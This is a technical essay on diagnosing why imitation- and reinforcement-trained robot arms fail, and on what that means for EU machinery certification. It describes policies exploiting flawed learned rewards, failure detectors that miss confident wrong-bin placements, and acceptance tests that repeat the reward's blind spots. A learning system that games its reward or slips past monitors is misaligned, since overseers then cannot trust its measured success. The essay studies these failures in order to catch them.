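Engineers can seldom tell from a single misplaced parcel why a robot failed. If they still have the robot, its recordings and its reward function, they can run six tests, though any of them can mislead. They can score the failed run with the training objective, retrain from the same starting policy on a measure of completion they trust, or break a correlation they suspect the policy relies on. They can also compare the policy's errors in situations the expert encountered with its errors in situations it reaches itself, remove past actions from its input, or fine-tune it briefly to see whether it already has the skill.

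This example returns to the warehouse, with invented figures. As before, the recordings pair the left bin with a camera by the door and the right bin with one on the opposite wall. Engineers trained an arm to imitate the recordings, then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning, using a learned reward model that scores video. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the imitation policy in the same way, but with rewards from a completion sensor that scans each parcel in its bin. In daily work, the pairing of camera and bin still matches the recordings for nine parcels in ten.

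| Policy and condition | Parcels in the wrong bin |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 12% |
| After further training on the learned reward | 26% |
| After the same training on the completion sensor | 13% |
| After imitation, with the cameras swapped for every parcel | 70% |

### How much did the reward contribute?

Scoring the failed runs with the training objective takes very little effort. If the reward model scores runs that put a parcel in the wrong bin higher than the attempts they are compared with, training on it will probably make that mistake more common. If it gives those runs a low score, the cause is more likely to be something other than the reward model.

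The gap between a reward model's average score for a type of failure and its average score for all episodes matters more than the failure score alone. On the drawer task of Luo and colleagues, RoboReward 8B gave wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.95 out of 1, but it also gave the average episode 0.79. Robometer's published recipe gave these failures 0.70, compared with 0.63 overall. Even that gap of 0.07 went with an 11-point rise in wrong-drawer failures.

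A high score also doesn't show that the reward caused the failure. In the same study, Robometer gave an average score of 0.59 to trials in which the physical arm opened the wrong drawer before any reward training, compared with 0.10 for all trials.

A low score can be misleading unless engineers compute the total reward exactly as it was computed in training. Wu and colleagues query their reward model only every few steps and repeat its latest score until the next query. A robot could collect reward for a position it held only briefly, so an engineer who scored only the final image would miss this. The test is harder to run on a policy trained only by imitation, because the loss is undefined wherever no expert has supplied the right action.

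Retraining a policy on a trusted measure shows how much the original reward contributed to the failure. In the warehouse, the wrong-bin rate was 26% with the learned reward and 13% with the completion sensor, so the choice of reward accounts for 13 points. The other 13 points would remain with a sound reward, and 12 of them were already present in the imitation policy. Comparing 26% with the imitation policy's 12% would slightly overstate the reward's effect, because further training can change a policy's behaviour whatever the reward.

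If each figure comes from 500 parcels, the 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points. The one-point difference between the imitation policy and the sensor-trained one has a margin of about 4, so it may be due to chance. These margins don't include the variation between training runs, which testing one run on more parcels doesn't reduce.

Luo and colleagues compared five Robometer runs with five control runs and got a p-value of 0.008 from a permutation test. The test reassigns the labels "Robometer" and "control" among the runs in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. There are 252 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With three runs per group, the lowest is 2/20, or 0.1, so a small company that can do only three runs per group can't get a convincing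 result from this test, however large the effect.

The comparison would also be unfair if one reward had changed the policy more than the other. Luo and colleagues checked this and found that the Robometer policies ended about as far from the starting policy as policies trained on rewards that did not increase wrong-drawer failures. The trusted measure may itself be incomplete. For example, a sensor that scans parcels in the right bin won't detect that the arm has started crushing them.

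An inherited failure may also come from earlier reward training rather than imitation. One of Luo's starting policies had already been trained on both learned rewards, and it opened the wrong drawer 16.6% of the time. Further Robometer training produced 5.3 percentage points more wrong-drawer failures than the control, compared with 9.2 points for the policy without that history. The drawer layouts differed, which may explain the smaller gap. Still, earlier reward training could have caused part of the 16.6%, and all of it would be counted as inherited in a comparison with the control.

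### What was wrong before the reward training?

To test for a camera shortcut, the engineers swap the cameras so that each parcel is filmed by the one previously paired with the other bin. The imitation policy now misplaces 70% of parcels. If the swap had only made the policy choose between the two bins at random, it would misplace about 50%, so it seems to be using the camera to choose the bin.

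A drop in success alone would have been weaker evidence of a shortcut, because unfamiliar images can also lower success. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to put objects on a plate in simulation. When they overlaid a strong, changing texture on the whole camera image, the success rate of the imitation-trained version fell from 78.1% to 50.5%. The textures had never been paired with any task, so the policy couldn't have learned them as a cue. It often dropped the object right after grasping it, apparently because it could no longer locate the plate. In the warehouse, the engineers could check whether unfamiliar images were causing the errors by moving the camera to a position that no recording used. If the robot chose the wrong bin just as often there, unfamiliarity would be a better explanation than the shortcut.

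The shortcut's share of the daily failures is also smaller than 70%. Only one parcel in ten comes with the "wrong" camera in normal work, so those parcels contribute 0.1 × 70%, or 7 of the 12 percentage points. The other 5 points come from the nine parcels in ten with the usual camera, which the arm misplaces 5.6% of the time. The shortcut can't explain those failures, because the usual camera indicates the correct bin.

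To find out whether the arm's own mistakes cause the remaining failures, the engineers let it sort parcels with the usual cameras, then ask operators for the right command in a sample of frames from those runs. Suppose the arm chooses a clearly wrong command in 1% of held-out demonstration frames and in 8% of frames from its own runs. Compounding errors could explain the difference, but so could a change in the warehouse, such as shinier packaging. To distinguish between these causes, the engineers also test the policy on frames recorded while operators steer the arm through a normal day's work. If the error rate there is still near 1%, the arm is creating the difficult situations itself.

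This comparison can exaggerate the problem, because every frame after the arm drops a parcel may count as an error. It is better to look for the frame where the arm first goes wrong. Operators may also disagree about the right command. Another option is to put the robot in an unfamiliar situation on purpose and see whether it recovers. Liu and colleagues moved the object to a new place a few steps into each attempt, and the imitation-trained policy then succeeded only 28.6% of the time. In the example they illustrate, the arm carried on despite the error in its position.

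If the engineers suspect that the arm copies its last movement, they can retrain it without past actions as input. Retraining is needed because blanking out the past actions would give the existing policy an unfamiliar input. If the original policy was copying, the retrained one should predict the recorded commands less accurately but sort parcels better. Even if it sorts worse, the original may still have been copying, because removing past actions also removes useful information. The engineers may also have to remove earlier camera frames, which can reveal the last movement.

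Getting stuck doesn't always mean that a robot is copying its previous action. Liu and colleagues found that their imitation-trained policy often stopped moving partway through a task. It received one image at a time, with no history, so it had no record of its last action to copy. The demonstrations, which came from a motion-planning program, contained many steps with almost no movement. Removing those steps, about a third of the total, greatly reduced the problem.

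The remaining test applies Shah and colleagues' definition of capability. The engineers briefly tune the policy on the task it fails, here with a few demonstrations of tilted parcels, and see whether it then succeeds. It is hard to decide how much tuning counts as brief. Liu and colleagues started from a VLA that did poorly on their task. Tuning it on 140 demonstrations roughly halved the reinforcement learning it needed, but the untuned version eventually earned about as much reward. After a short test, engineers might have judged the untuned model incapable.

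The T-shirt experiment by Amin and colleagues comes closest to running this test on a physical robot. They laid a shirt flat in a position from which their policy often failed to fold it correctly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or corrections, the robot folded it with the collar facing up 97% of the time. Their method explores little beyond what the policy already does, so the policy could probably fold the shirt correctly some of the time before this training. But the training wasn't brief, since 1,200 attempts would take about 67 hours if each used its full 200 seconds.

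### Why the contributions don't simply add up

According to the retraining test, half of the 26% came from the reward. Fixing the camera shortcut can probably reduce this half as well as the other, because reward training amplifies what the policy already does.

In the idealised model, reward training multiplies the odds of an outcome by a factor that depends on the scores. The odds of a wrong bin rise from 0.12/0.88 = 0.136 to 0.26/0.74 = 0.351, a factor of about 2.6. If the engineers remove the shortcut before reward training, the imitation policy misplaces 5.6% of parcels (odds of 0.059). Reward training then multiplies those odds by the same factor, which gives odds of 0.152, or a wrong-bin rate of 13%. A similar calculation for the completion sensor gives the last figure in this table.

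| | Shortcut remains | Shortcut removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 26% | 13% |
| Completion sensor | 13% | 6% |

Either repair alone would halve the failures, so the engineers could reasonably begin with the cheaper one. This calculation assumes that right-bin and wrong-bin attempts keep the same average scores and that training produces no new kinds of behaviour. Real training won't match it exactly, but the calculation does show that failures on the same parcels can be both due to the reward and preventable by fixing the imitation policy.

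### Choosing a remedy

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy | A remedy that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward favours the wrong outcome | Wrong bins rise more than in a control with a trusted reward | Repair or replace the reward | Longer training on the same reward |
| A shortcut | The arm does the other task when the pairing breaks | Demonstrations of the missing combinations | More demonstrations with the same pairing |
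| Compounding errors | More errors in the arm's own situations than in the operators' | Corrections in the situations the arm reaches, as in DAgger | More flawless demonstrations |
| Copying past actions | Better sorting, but worse prediction, without the history | Hide or suppress what the history reveals about the last action | A longer history |
| Missing information | Errors persist with more data, even in the operators' situations | Another sensor | More labels for the same images |
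| A missing skill | Brief tuning barely helps | Teaching the skill, or a different gripper | A clearer instruction |

A sound reward does not remove a shortcut if practice repeats the old pairings. Suppose the engineers fine-tune the imitation policy using the completion sensor as the reward, and every practice parcel comes with its usual camera. An arm that follows the camera then gets the same reward as one that follows the instruction, so the reward does not push the policy from one rule to the other. Operator corrections have the same limitation, because operators see no error to correct as long as following the camera leads to the right bin.

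Bridging demonstrations would break the correlation between camera and bin, but there may be an easier option. Xing and colleagues recommend systematically varying the factors that matter and holding a factor constant if it is inessential and hard to vary properly. The warehouse could record both kinds of parcel with a single camera and leave that camera in place. The viewpoint would then provide no information about the bin, although the arm might not work from any other viewpoint.

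Collecting more demonstrations is often the easiest remedy, but it may do little to reduce compounding errors. Liu and colleagues trained their VLA on up to 64,000 scripted demonstrations and found that success levelled off at about 16,000. The version trained on 16,000 succeeded 28.6% of the time when the object moved. If none of the demonstrations includes a missed grasp, even tens of thousands of them give the policy little information about what to do after one.

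Treating a shortcut as a missing skill also wastes effort, because the engineers teach the arm something it can already do. They might record hundreds of careful placements in the right bin, all with the wall camera. Success with the usual cameras might even improve, which would make the remedy look effective, but the arm would still fail with the other camera.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

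Some remedies, such as reinforcement learning, address several causes at once. A robot that practises this way trains in situations its own actions produce, which an imitation policy does not. If the practice is varied enough and the reward is sound, the robot also earns less reward when it relies on a misleading cue.

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison by fine-tuning two versions of the same model, OpenVLA, one on 16,000 demonstrations and the other by reinforcement learning in simulation. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it on the plate. They then changed one aspect of the task at a time. The "loss" columns show how much of its usual success each version lost.

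| Condition | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Loss, imitation | Loss, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| New table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 8% | 10% |
| Strong image noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 35% | 29% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 42% | 24% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 57% | 15% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 63% | 21% |

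Reinforcement learning helped most where the robot had to act from unusual positions or recover from a disturbance. During practice, the arm covered more of the workspace and more gripper angles than the demonstrations did, and it learned to try again after a failed grasp. These gains would be expected if compounding errors were the imitation policy's main weakness. When the visual conditions changed, the imitation and reinforcement learning policies lost about the same proportion of their performance. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither training method added robustness to changes in appearance beyond what the policy gained from training on 16 tables.

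The comparison probably overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning somewhat, because the scripted demonstrations contained no recoveries, whereas people who steer a robot make mistakes and correct them. The experiment also covers only one kind of task, in simulation. It didn't include a cue that predicted the right action in training, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would remove a camera shortcut. *Many Ways to Succeed* (October 2026) similarly summarises the wider research: reinforcement learning fine-tuning can particularly improve a VLA's understanding of instructions and objects and the robustness of its movements, but researchers have paid less attention to how it changes the range of successful behaviours.

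Amin and colleagues ran their experiments on physical robots. In the ordinary T-shirt and shorts task, the robots practised without corrections, and one round of 300 attempts raised success above 90%. A second round mainly made them faster. Box assembly needed more data, with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with human corrections in each round. Boxes completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the original rate after the second, so an engineer who judged the remedy after one round might have abandoned it.

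Corrections alone would probably not have achieved this. Amin and colleagues point out that interventions disrupt the robot's work, vary in quality even when experts make them, and can't improve subtle things such as overall speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. Their method also treats every corrective action as good, so the robot is trained to imitate even clumsy corrections.

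Which algorithm works best seems to depend on how engineers collect the data. Liu and colleagues found that PPO, a standard method that updates a policy from its own fresh attempts, worked better than two alternatives. Amin and colleagues found that a version of PPO struggled to improve on their starting policy. They trained it on data already collected for their own method, rather than only on fresh attempts, and had to keep its updates very small to make training stable. Fresh attempts are much easier to collect in a simulator than on a robot, so a result from one setting may not hold in the other.

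Reinforcement learning adds the reward to the list of possible faults. The simulator in Liu's experiment could check which object the arm was holding, so a policy couldn't earn any reward by placing the wrong one. A warehouse usually has no such check. Even in a simulator, if the 0.1 reward for holding the object were available at every step, an arm could earn more by holding on until time ran out than by putting the object down.

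In Amin and colleagues' experiments, people judged several aspects of each attempt and combined them into a label of success or failure. Human labels are harder to exploit than a video model, but the reported success rates are based on the same kind of labels. If the labels miss a fault, such as a shirt stretched by hasty folding, training can make that fault more common without changing the measured success rate. The reward also penalizes the robot for each step it takes, so haste is a plausible side effect. To detect such a fault, an engineer needs a measurement that was not used in the reward.

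Wu and colleagues offer a more cautious way to use a learned reward on physical robots. They use predicted progress to weight each recorded action in behaviour cloning, rather than letting the policy practise against the reward. This improved on ordinary imitation in all four of their physical tasks. Because the recordings are fixed, training can't lead the policy to new situations that fool the reward model. But if the recordings include parcels placed neatly in the wrong bin, and the model scores them highly, the policy will learn from those too. Collecting new recordings with the improved policy and weighting them the same way would bring back some of the original risk.

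### Can a detector catch a confident mistake?

Engineers can also leave the policy as it is and add a detector that raises an alarm when a run appears to be failing. The robot can then stop, back up or request help. Since the detector doesn't need to identify the cause, it could in principle help with every fault in the table.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, train a detector called FAIL-Detect on successful runs alone. The version they recommend learns to transform the observations from those runs into random noise with a known distribution. During a new run, the detector looks only at the most recent observations. If they turn into unusually large noise, it raises an alarm, because they are probably unlike anything in the successful runs.

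This works for a parcel that hangs from one corner, but much less well for the camera shortcut. When the arm carries a parcel smoothly to the left bin, past the door camera, every image resembles a successful run, and the action is wrong only because it doesn't match the instruction. FAIL-Detect's recommended score uses image features and the robot's joint readings, and Xu and colleagues designed it for policies that each do one task. Adding the instruction to the input would make the crossed combination of camera and instruction look unfamiliar, but the alarm would then also go off when the arm ignored the camera and sorted the parcel correctly.

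Unfamiliar situations don't always lead to failure, either. In one of Xu and colleagues' physical tests, a robot trained to clean up spills with only white and grey towels sometimes succeeded with a green one. *SAFE* (2025) criticises treating unfamiliarity as a sign of failure in general-purpose robots, because they can often do tasks that are new to them.

SAFE's own detector learns from both successes and failures. It uses a small network to compute a failure score from the signals in a VLA's final layer, just before they become actions. People or a simulator label each run as a success or a failure, but don't need to mark when it went wrong. The idea came from a plot in which signals from failing runs on different tasks fell into the same region. In one example, the signals entered this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot.

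| Method | Average AUROC on new tasks, in simulation |
|---|---|
| VLA's own uncertainty about its actions | 0.54–0.62 |
| Density score from FAIL-Detect | 0.71 |
| Best other method | 0.74 |
| SAFE, two versions | 0.77 and 0.78 |

In the first row, the probabilities that the VLAs assigned to their own actions indicated failure only slightly better than guessing, which would give an AUROC of 0.5. A robot can evidently fail while its policy assigns high probability to its actions. The first row covers only the two models that produce such probabilities, while the other rows average over four combinations of model and benchmark.

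SAFE's better score doesn't show whether it catches competent errors, because an overall AUROC combines all kinds of failure. Suppose one failure in five is a neat placement in the wrong bin, and a detector does no better than chance on these (AUROC 0.5) but has an AUROC of 0.85 on the other failures. Its overall AUROC is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.78. A detector with SAFE's average could therefore be useless against the failures that reward training made more common in the warehouse.

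Grant and colleagues could identify the type of instruction from a VLA's internal signals even when the instruction hardly affected what the robot did. If those signals also show where the arm is going, a detector could learn to recognise when the movement doesn't match the instruction, provided its training runs included wrong-bin placements labelled as failures. But a run that follows a shortcut may produce much the same signals as a successful run of the practised task, which would leave the detector little to learn from.

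The statistical guarantees of both methods don't help here, because they limit only false alarms, not missed failures. Each method sets its alarm threshold using a separate group of successful runs, so that a new successful run should trigger a false alarm with at most a chosen probability, such as 5%. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy this guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that new successful runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, which is doubtful when the robot starts on a new task.

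The test with swapped cameras has already produced competent errors, so engineers can measure the gap by running the detector on those episodes and counting the alarms separately from those for dropped and tilted parcels. If the detector misses most of the competent errors, a barcode scanner at each bin would be a better alarm, although it would go off only after the parcel had landed.

The alarm should also come from a different source than the reward. If the engineers used their learned reward model to decide which runs had failed, it would label many wrong-bin placements as successes, and a detector trained on those labels would learn not to flag them.

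## Does the distinction matter for safety certification?

A robot arm that puts parcels in the wrong bin wastes the warehouse's time and money. Before a company can sell the arm, somebody also has to judge whether it might hurt people. Assessors mainly want to know what could injure someone and how likely that is, so they may see no reason to ask whether a policy learned from a bad reward or from misleading recordings. How much that question matters depends on the kind of harm and on the evidence the manufacturer offers.

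### What an assessor judges

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will be the European Union's main law on machine safety from 20 January 2027. It defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and a risk as a combination of how likely an injury is and how serious it would be. The warehouse arm's hazards include an elbow that could strike a passer-by, a gripper that could trap a hand against a bin, and a heavy parcel that could fall on someone's foot.

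The manufacturer has to identify such hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them in a fixed order. It first removes the hazard by design if possible, then adds protective measures, then warns users about any remaining risk. A safety function is one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk, such as a circuit that stops the arm when someone steps through a light beam. Sorting parcels isn't normally a safety function, so an arm that sorts badly can still be safe.

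Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues call this arguably the most difficult step for general-purpose AI, because it combines moral and technical judgement (*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, 2024). They point out that engineers in mature fields can sometimes just look up a threshold in an approved standard.

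ISO revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the standards committee, the old edition required nearly the same reliability from every safety function, while the new one lists the functions separately and gives each a default "performance level". A protective stop, which halts dangerous movements when a protective device triggers it, has level d, and an emergency stop has level c. Under ISO 13849-1, which defines these levels, level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, and level c fewer than three. Designers can choose a different level if they justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

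On 7 September 2026, the Commission listed the European version of ISO 10218 under the Machinery Directive, so manufacturers that follow the standard can now presume that they meet the Directive's corresponding requirements. But the Directive, which the Regulation replaces, expires in January 2027. According to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a trade association report, the Commission aims to carry the vast majority of existing standards over to the Regulation.

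### Broken parts and faulty designs

Safety engineers already sort failures by cause, though not in the way alignment researchers do. IEC 61508, the basic international standard on functional safety, separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. A relay wearing out is a random failure. Engineers can't predict when it will happen, but they can estimate the failure rate from records of similar relays. A systematic failure is caused by the design, the software or the procedures, and it recurs under the same conditions until someone corrects that cause.

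All four of the warehouse's faults are systematic in this sense, because nothing in the arm had worn out. They can look random, especially when the policy refines random noise into commands, but the trained weights determine how often that noise leads to a mistake. Redundancy, the usual protection against random failures, therefore doesn't work. A second relay helps because two relays seldom fail in the same hour, but a second copy of the camera-following policy would choose the same wrong bin as the first, and so would any other arm running the same weights.

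A car can also behave dangerously when no part has failed. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers danger that results from an insufficient specification or insufficient performance. Either can have no effect until a "triggering condition" occurs, such as low sun shining into a camera. Manufacturers are expected to test known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones.

In ISO 21448, "specification" means the engineers' description of what the system should do, which may be quite different from the reward. The standard's distinction between insufficient specification and insufficient performance therefore differs from the distinction between a bad objective and a bad generalisation, although the two look similar. Suppose the warehouse's requirements said "put each parcel in the bin named in its instruction". The camera arm's performance was insufficient, and the triggering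 condition was a parcel filmed by the other camera. The arm that earned reward for either bin had the same adequate requirement, but the reward failed to express it. If the requirements never mentioned crushed parcels, the specification would be insufficient even if training went perfectly. ISO 21448 doesn't apply to warehouse arms, but a robot maker that borrows its categories shouldn't assume that "insufficient specification" means "gamed reward".

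### European rules for machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation has a narrow category for machine learning. Its list of products with the strictest assessment includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. A notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products) must be involved for everything on this list, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission.

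A camera system that learned to recognise people and stops the arm when one approaches could belong on the list. A policy that sorts parcels probably doesn't, because it doesn't ensure a safety function. Even when a machine qualifies, the independent assessment by notified bodies covers only the embedded learning system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). A notified body would examine the person detector and leave the sorting policy to the manufacturer.

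It is also unclear which systems count as "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company that sells this kind of assessment, points out that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition. It argues that a model with fixed weights may still count if its training taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs, a reading that would cover almost any neural network. Read more literally, the term would cover only systems that keep learning in use. That would exclude a person detector with fixed weights, although covariate shift affects such models too. For example, a detector that learned to recognise people by their high-visibility vests would miss a visitor in a grey coat.

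An official guide may settle the question, although it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the Machinery Expert Group endorsed the official guide's first four chapters, which cover subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The draft on AI-based safety functions did not yet have the full approval of the group writing the guide. Several industry associations had asked to postpone the independent assessment of AI systems until at least 24 months after the guide settles the topic. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed this.

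Other requirements apply to the whole machine, regardless of why it went wrong. Under the European Union's text, errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. This covers errors caused by a bad reward as well as those caused by a camera shortcut. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also not perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". Engineers can enforce the movement space with joint limits, but the defined task is harder to enforce because the wrong drawer may be 20 cm from the right one. Opening the wrong drawer breaks the rule if the manufacturer defined the task as "open the drawer in the instruction", but not if the task was "open drawers".

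In July 2026, the European Union amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which exempts machinery from most of the Act's high-risk requirements and obliges the Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also clarifies that, under the AI Act, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. But the Act's definition of "safety component" still includes any component whose malfunction endangers people or property. A sorting policy could therefore meet the definition without having any protective purpose, though most such policies may still not count as high-risk, because the Act sets further conditions for that.

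Engineers who want to use AI in a safety function have little guidance to consult in the meantime. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (August 2026), an article from the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, says that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Regulation. Manufacturers may instead rely on suitable standards under the AI Act. IBF Solutions describes the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 as the first basis for developing AI-based safety functions. However, technical reports give information and advice and don't set requirements that a product must meet.

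Humanoid robots fit the existing standards even less well. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), ISO 10218-1 covers robots in industrial environments and excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so a humanoid that stocks shelves while customers walk past would probably fall outside it. ISO has started a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. Such robots need different rules partly because, unlike a bolted-down arm, a two-legged robot can fall on someone when it loses power.

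### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose the warehouse handles chemicals that react dangerously with each other, so it keeps them in separate bins. Putting a chemical in the wrong bin is then a hazard, and the manufacturer has to show that the arm rarely does this. The manufacturer runs 3,000 trials without a failure.

If the arm fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, a clean run of n trials has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

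(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.1% on an arm's failure rate if the arm completes 3,000 trials without a failure. An arm with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

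The trials have to be independent. If the manufacturer runs 30 sessions of 100 parcels, and something like the camera's calibration decides whether a whole session succeeds, the test amounts to 30 trials and the bound is 9.5%. Individual commands are even less suitable as trials. Fifteen runs of 200 steps contain 3,000 commands, but an early mistake affects every command after it, so the runs should be counted instead. Fifteen runs without a failure give a bound of 18%.

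Repeated attempts also weaken the test. An arm that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing without a failure. If the engineers submit 20 versions with this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The version they keep may have passed by luck, even if it was never trained on the test score.

Even a properly conducted test covers only the conditions it sampled. Suppose the arm always chooses the bin that usually goes with the camera, so it fails whenever a parcel's camera and bin don't match. If one parcel in 3,000 is mismatched under the test conditions, the true failure rate is about 0.03%, well below the bound, and the arm has a 37% chance of sorting 3,000 parcels without a failure. A year later, the warehouse rearranges its conveyor belts and half the parcels are mismatched, so the arm fails half the time. The test result was correct for the old layout, but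 it no longer applies after this covariate shift.

The manufacturer can guard against this particular change by testing each of the warehouse's four combinations of bin and camera separately. If the failure rate is at most 0.1% in each, it is at most 0.1% overall, however often each combination occurs. This takes about 4,400 trials without a failure per combination, or 17,500 in all. Each combination needs more trials than a single bound would, because with four bounds there is a higher chance that at least one is wrong.

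That approach works only for conditions someone has thought of. If 1% of parcels later arrive in packaging that the tests never included, the tests give no upper bound on the failure rate for those parcels, so even with a bound of 0.1% on the rest, the overall bound is about 1.1%. An assessor who knows that shortcuts can depend on camera position will ask for tests of the crossed combinations, while one who knows only that the arm "sometimes picks the wrong bin" may accept a test on another 3,000 parcels from an ordinary week.

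This is a practical problem for products that stay in use for years. Under guidance from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, a type-examination certificate is valid for up to five years. A warehouse may change its lighting and uniforms several times in that period, and a learned person detector that passed on the first day would then have to detect people who look quite different from those in its tests.

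### When the test repeats the reward's mistake

A clean result also means little if the test doesn't recognise failures. Let d be the fraction of real failures that the scorer detects. The test then limits d × p, not p, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd)

If the scorer detects half of all failures, 3,000 trials without a recorded failure give an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, but they give no bound if it detects none.

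On Luo and colleagues' drawer task, Robometer accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of real successes. If those rates held for other policies, a robot that always opened the wrong drawer would score higher on a Robometer-based acceptance test than one that always opened the right drawer.

Training against the same scorer makes the problem worse. Suppose that a policy opens the wrong drawer in 17% of its failures, as Luo's starting policy does, and that the scorer detects 11% of those failures and all the others. It detects about 85% of failures overall, so 3,000 trials with no detected failures give an upper bound of 0.12% on the failure rate. If training then removes the failures that the scorer always detects, only wrong-drawer failures are left. The detection rate falls to 11%, and the same test result gives a bound of 0.9%. An assessor who used the detection rate measured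 before training would set the bound almost eight times too low.

The acceptance test should therefore use a measurement that played no part in training. A different reward model may not be independent enough, since RoboReward 8B also gave high scores for the wrong drawer. Human judges can also make the same mistake as the reward, as happened with Christiano's simulated hand. A sensor on the drawer or a second camera at a different angle is more likely to make different mistakes from the reward. For the same reason, held-out prediction error can't serve as the acceptance test for an imitation policy.

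*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) makes a similar argument from the premise that a training objective is only a proxy for what designers want. In one example, a robot earns reward for putting a cup of water in the right place, but the reward doesn't penalize spilling water on nearby electronics. Bharadhwaj proposes that people watch the robot under controlled variations of its tasks and mark each stretch of behaviour as acceptable or not. A buyer would receive a sheet listing the results for each task. The paper's example sheet shows scores of 0.87 for one task and 0.52 for another.

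The proposal hasn't been tested in experiments, and Bharadhwaj acknowledges that people can't watch robots through days of training. He doesn't discuss the risk of having the same auditors shape the training and judge the finished robot. Because they would change the reward whenever they disliked what they saw, training could over time favour behaviour that they fail to notice. Using a separate group for the final test would reduce this risk.

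An assessor who knows which faults are plausible can ask for the evidence that an ordinary test leaves out.

| Suspected fault | What a clean ordinary test can miss | Evidence to add |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed reward | Failures that the scorer accepts | Outcomes measured by something that training never used |
| Shortcut | Combinations that break the misleading pairing | Enough trials in each combination |
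| Compounding errors | Rare grasps and disturbances | Whole runs that start from bad positions |
| Missing skill | Demanding cases that the test left out | Trials of those cases, or a limit on what the robot may handle |

These tests are less demanding than a full diagnosis, because the assessor doesn't have to prove which fault caused any particular failure.

### The case for ignoring the cause

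Many safety engineers could reply that an assessor shouldn't trust the policy at all. Engineers can assume that the policy may issue any command at any moment, for any reason, and show that the rest of the machine prevents injury. This approach has long worked for building safe machines, and it has clear advantages here.

Under ISO 10218-2, for example, a robot must have a reduced-speed function that limits it to 250 mm per second. At that speed, a 10 kg part of the arm has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 5 joules at one metre per second. If the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop, it travels at most 50 mm in that time. The energy and stopping distance are the same whether the fault is a gamed reward, a copied movement or a bad grasp, provided that the speed limit works independently of the policy.

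IBF Solutions describes similar protection for robots that work next to people without a fence. The standard limits the force and pressure of contact, and it treats trapping a person's hand differently from pushing their arm. The new edition reduces the requirements for the controls of robots that are too weak to pose a significant hazard.

The evidence for such safeguards is also much stronger than the evidence for a policy. To show fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours by testing alone, a manufacturer would need three million hours without such a failure, or about 342 years with a single robot. Engineers avoid this by calculating the failure rate from the known failure rates of parts, the use of duplicate circuits and the share of faults that self-tests detect. They have no comparable method for a large neural network. As Bharadhwaj notes, theoretical guarantees for deep networks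 under changed conditions are largely trivial. An arm that sorts 200 parcels an hour with a failure rate of 0.1% makes a mistake every five hours on average, which would be unacceptable for a protective stop.

This argument seems right for injuries caused by the robot's own movement. An assessor gains little by knowing why an arm swung towards a person if a light beam and an independent stop halt it in time. The certificate doesn't depend on the distinction between faults, though it still matters to the engineers who have to fix the arm.

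### Harms that force limits don't prevent

The argument is weaker when the safeguard is a trained model. If the arm stops because a neural network has recognised a person, the stop is only as reliable as that network, which can rely on vests to recognise people or fail in unfamiliar light. A certifier then has to ask all the questions about the detector that the safeguard was supposed to make unnecessary for the policy.

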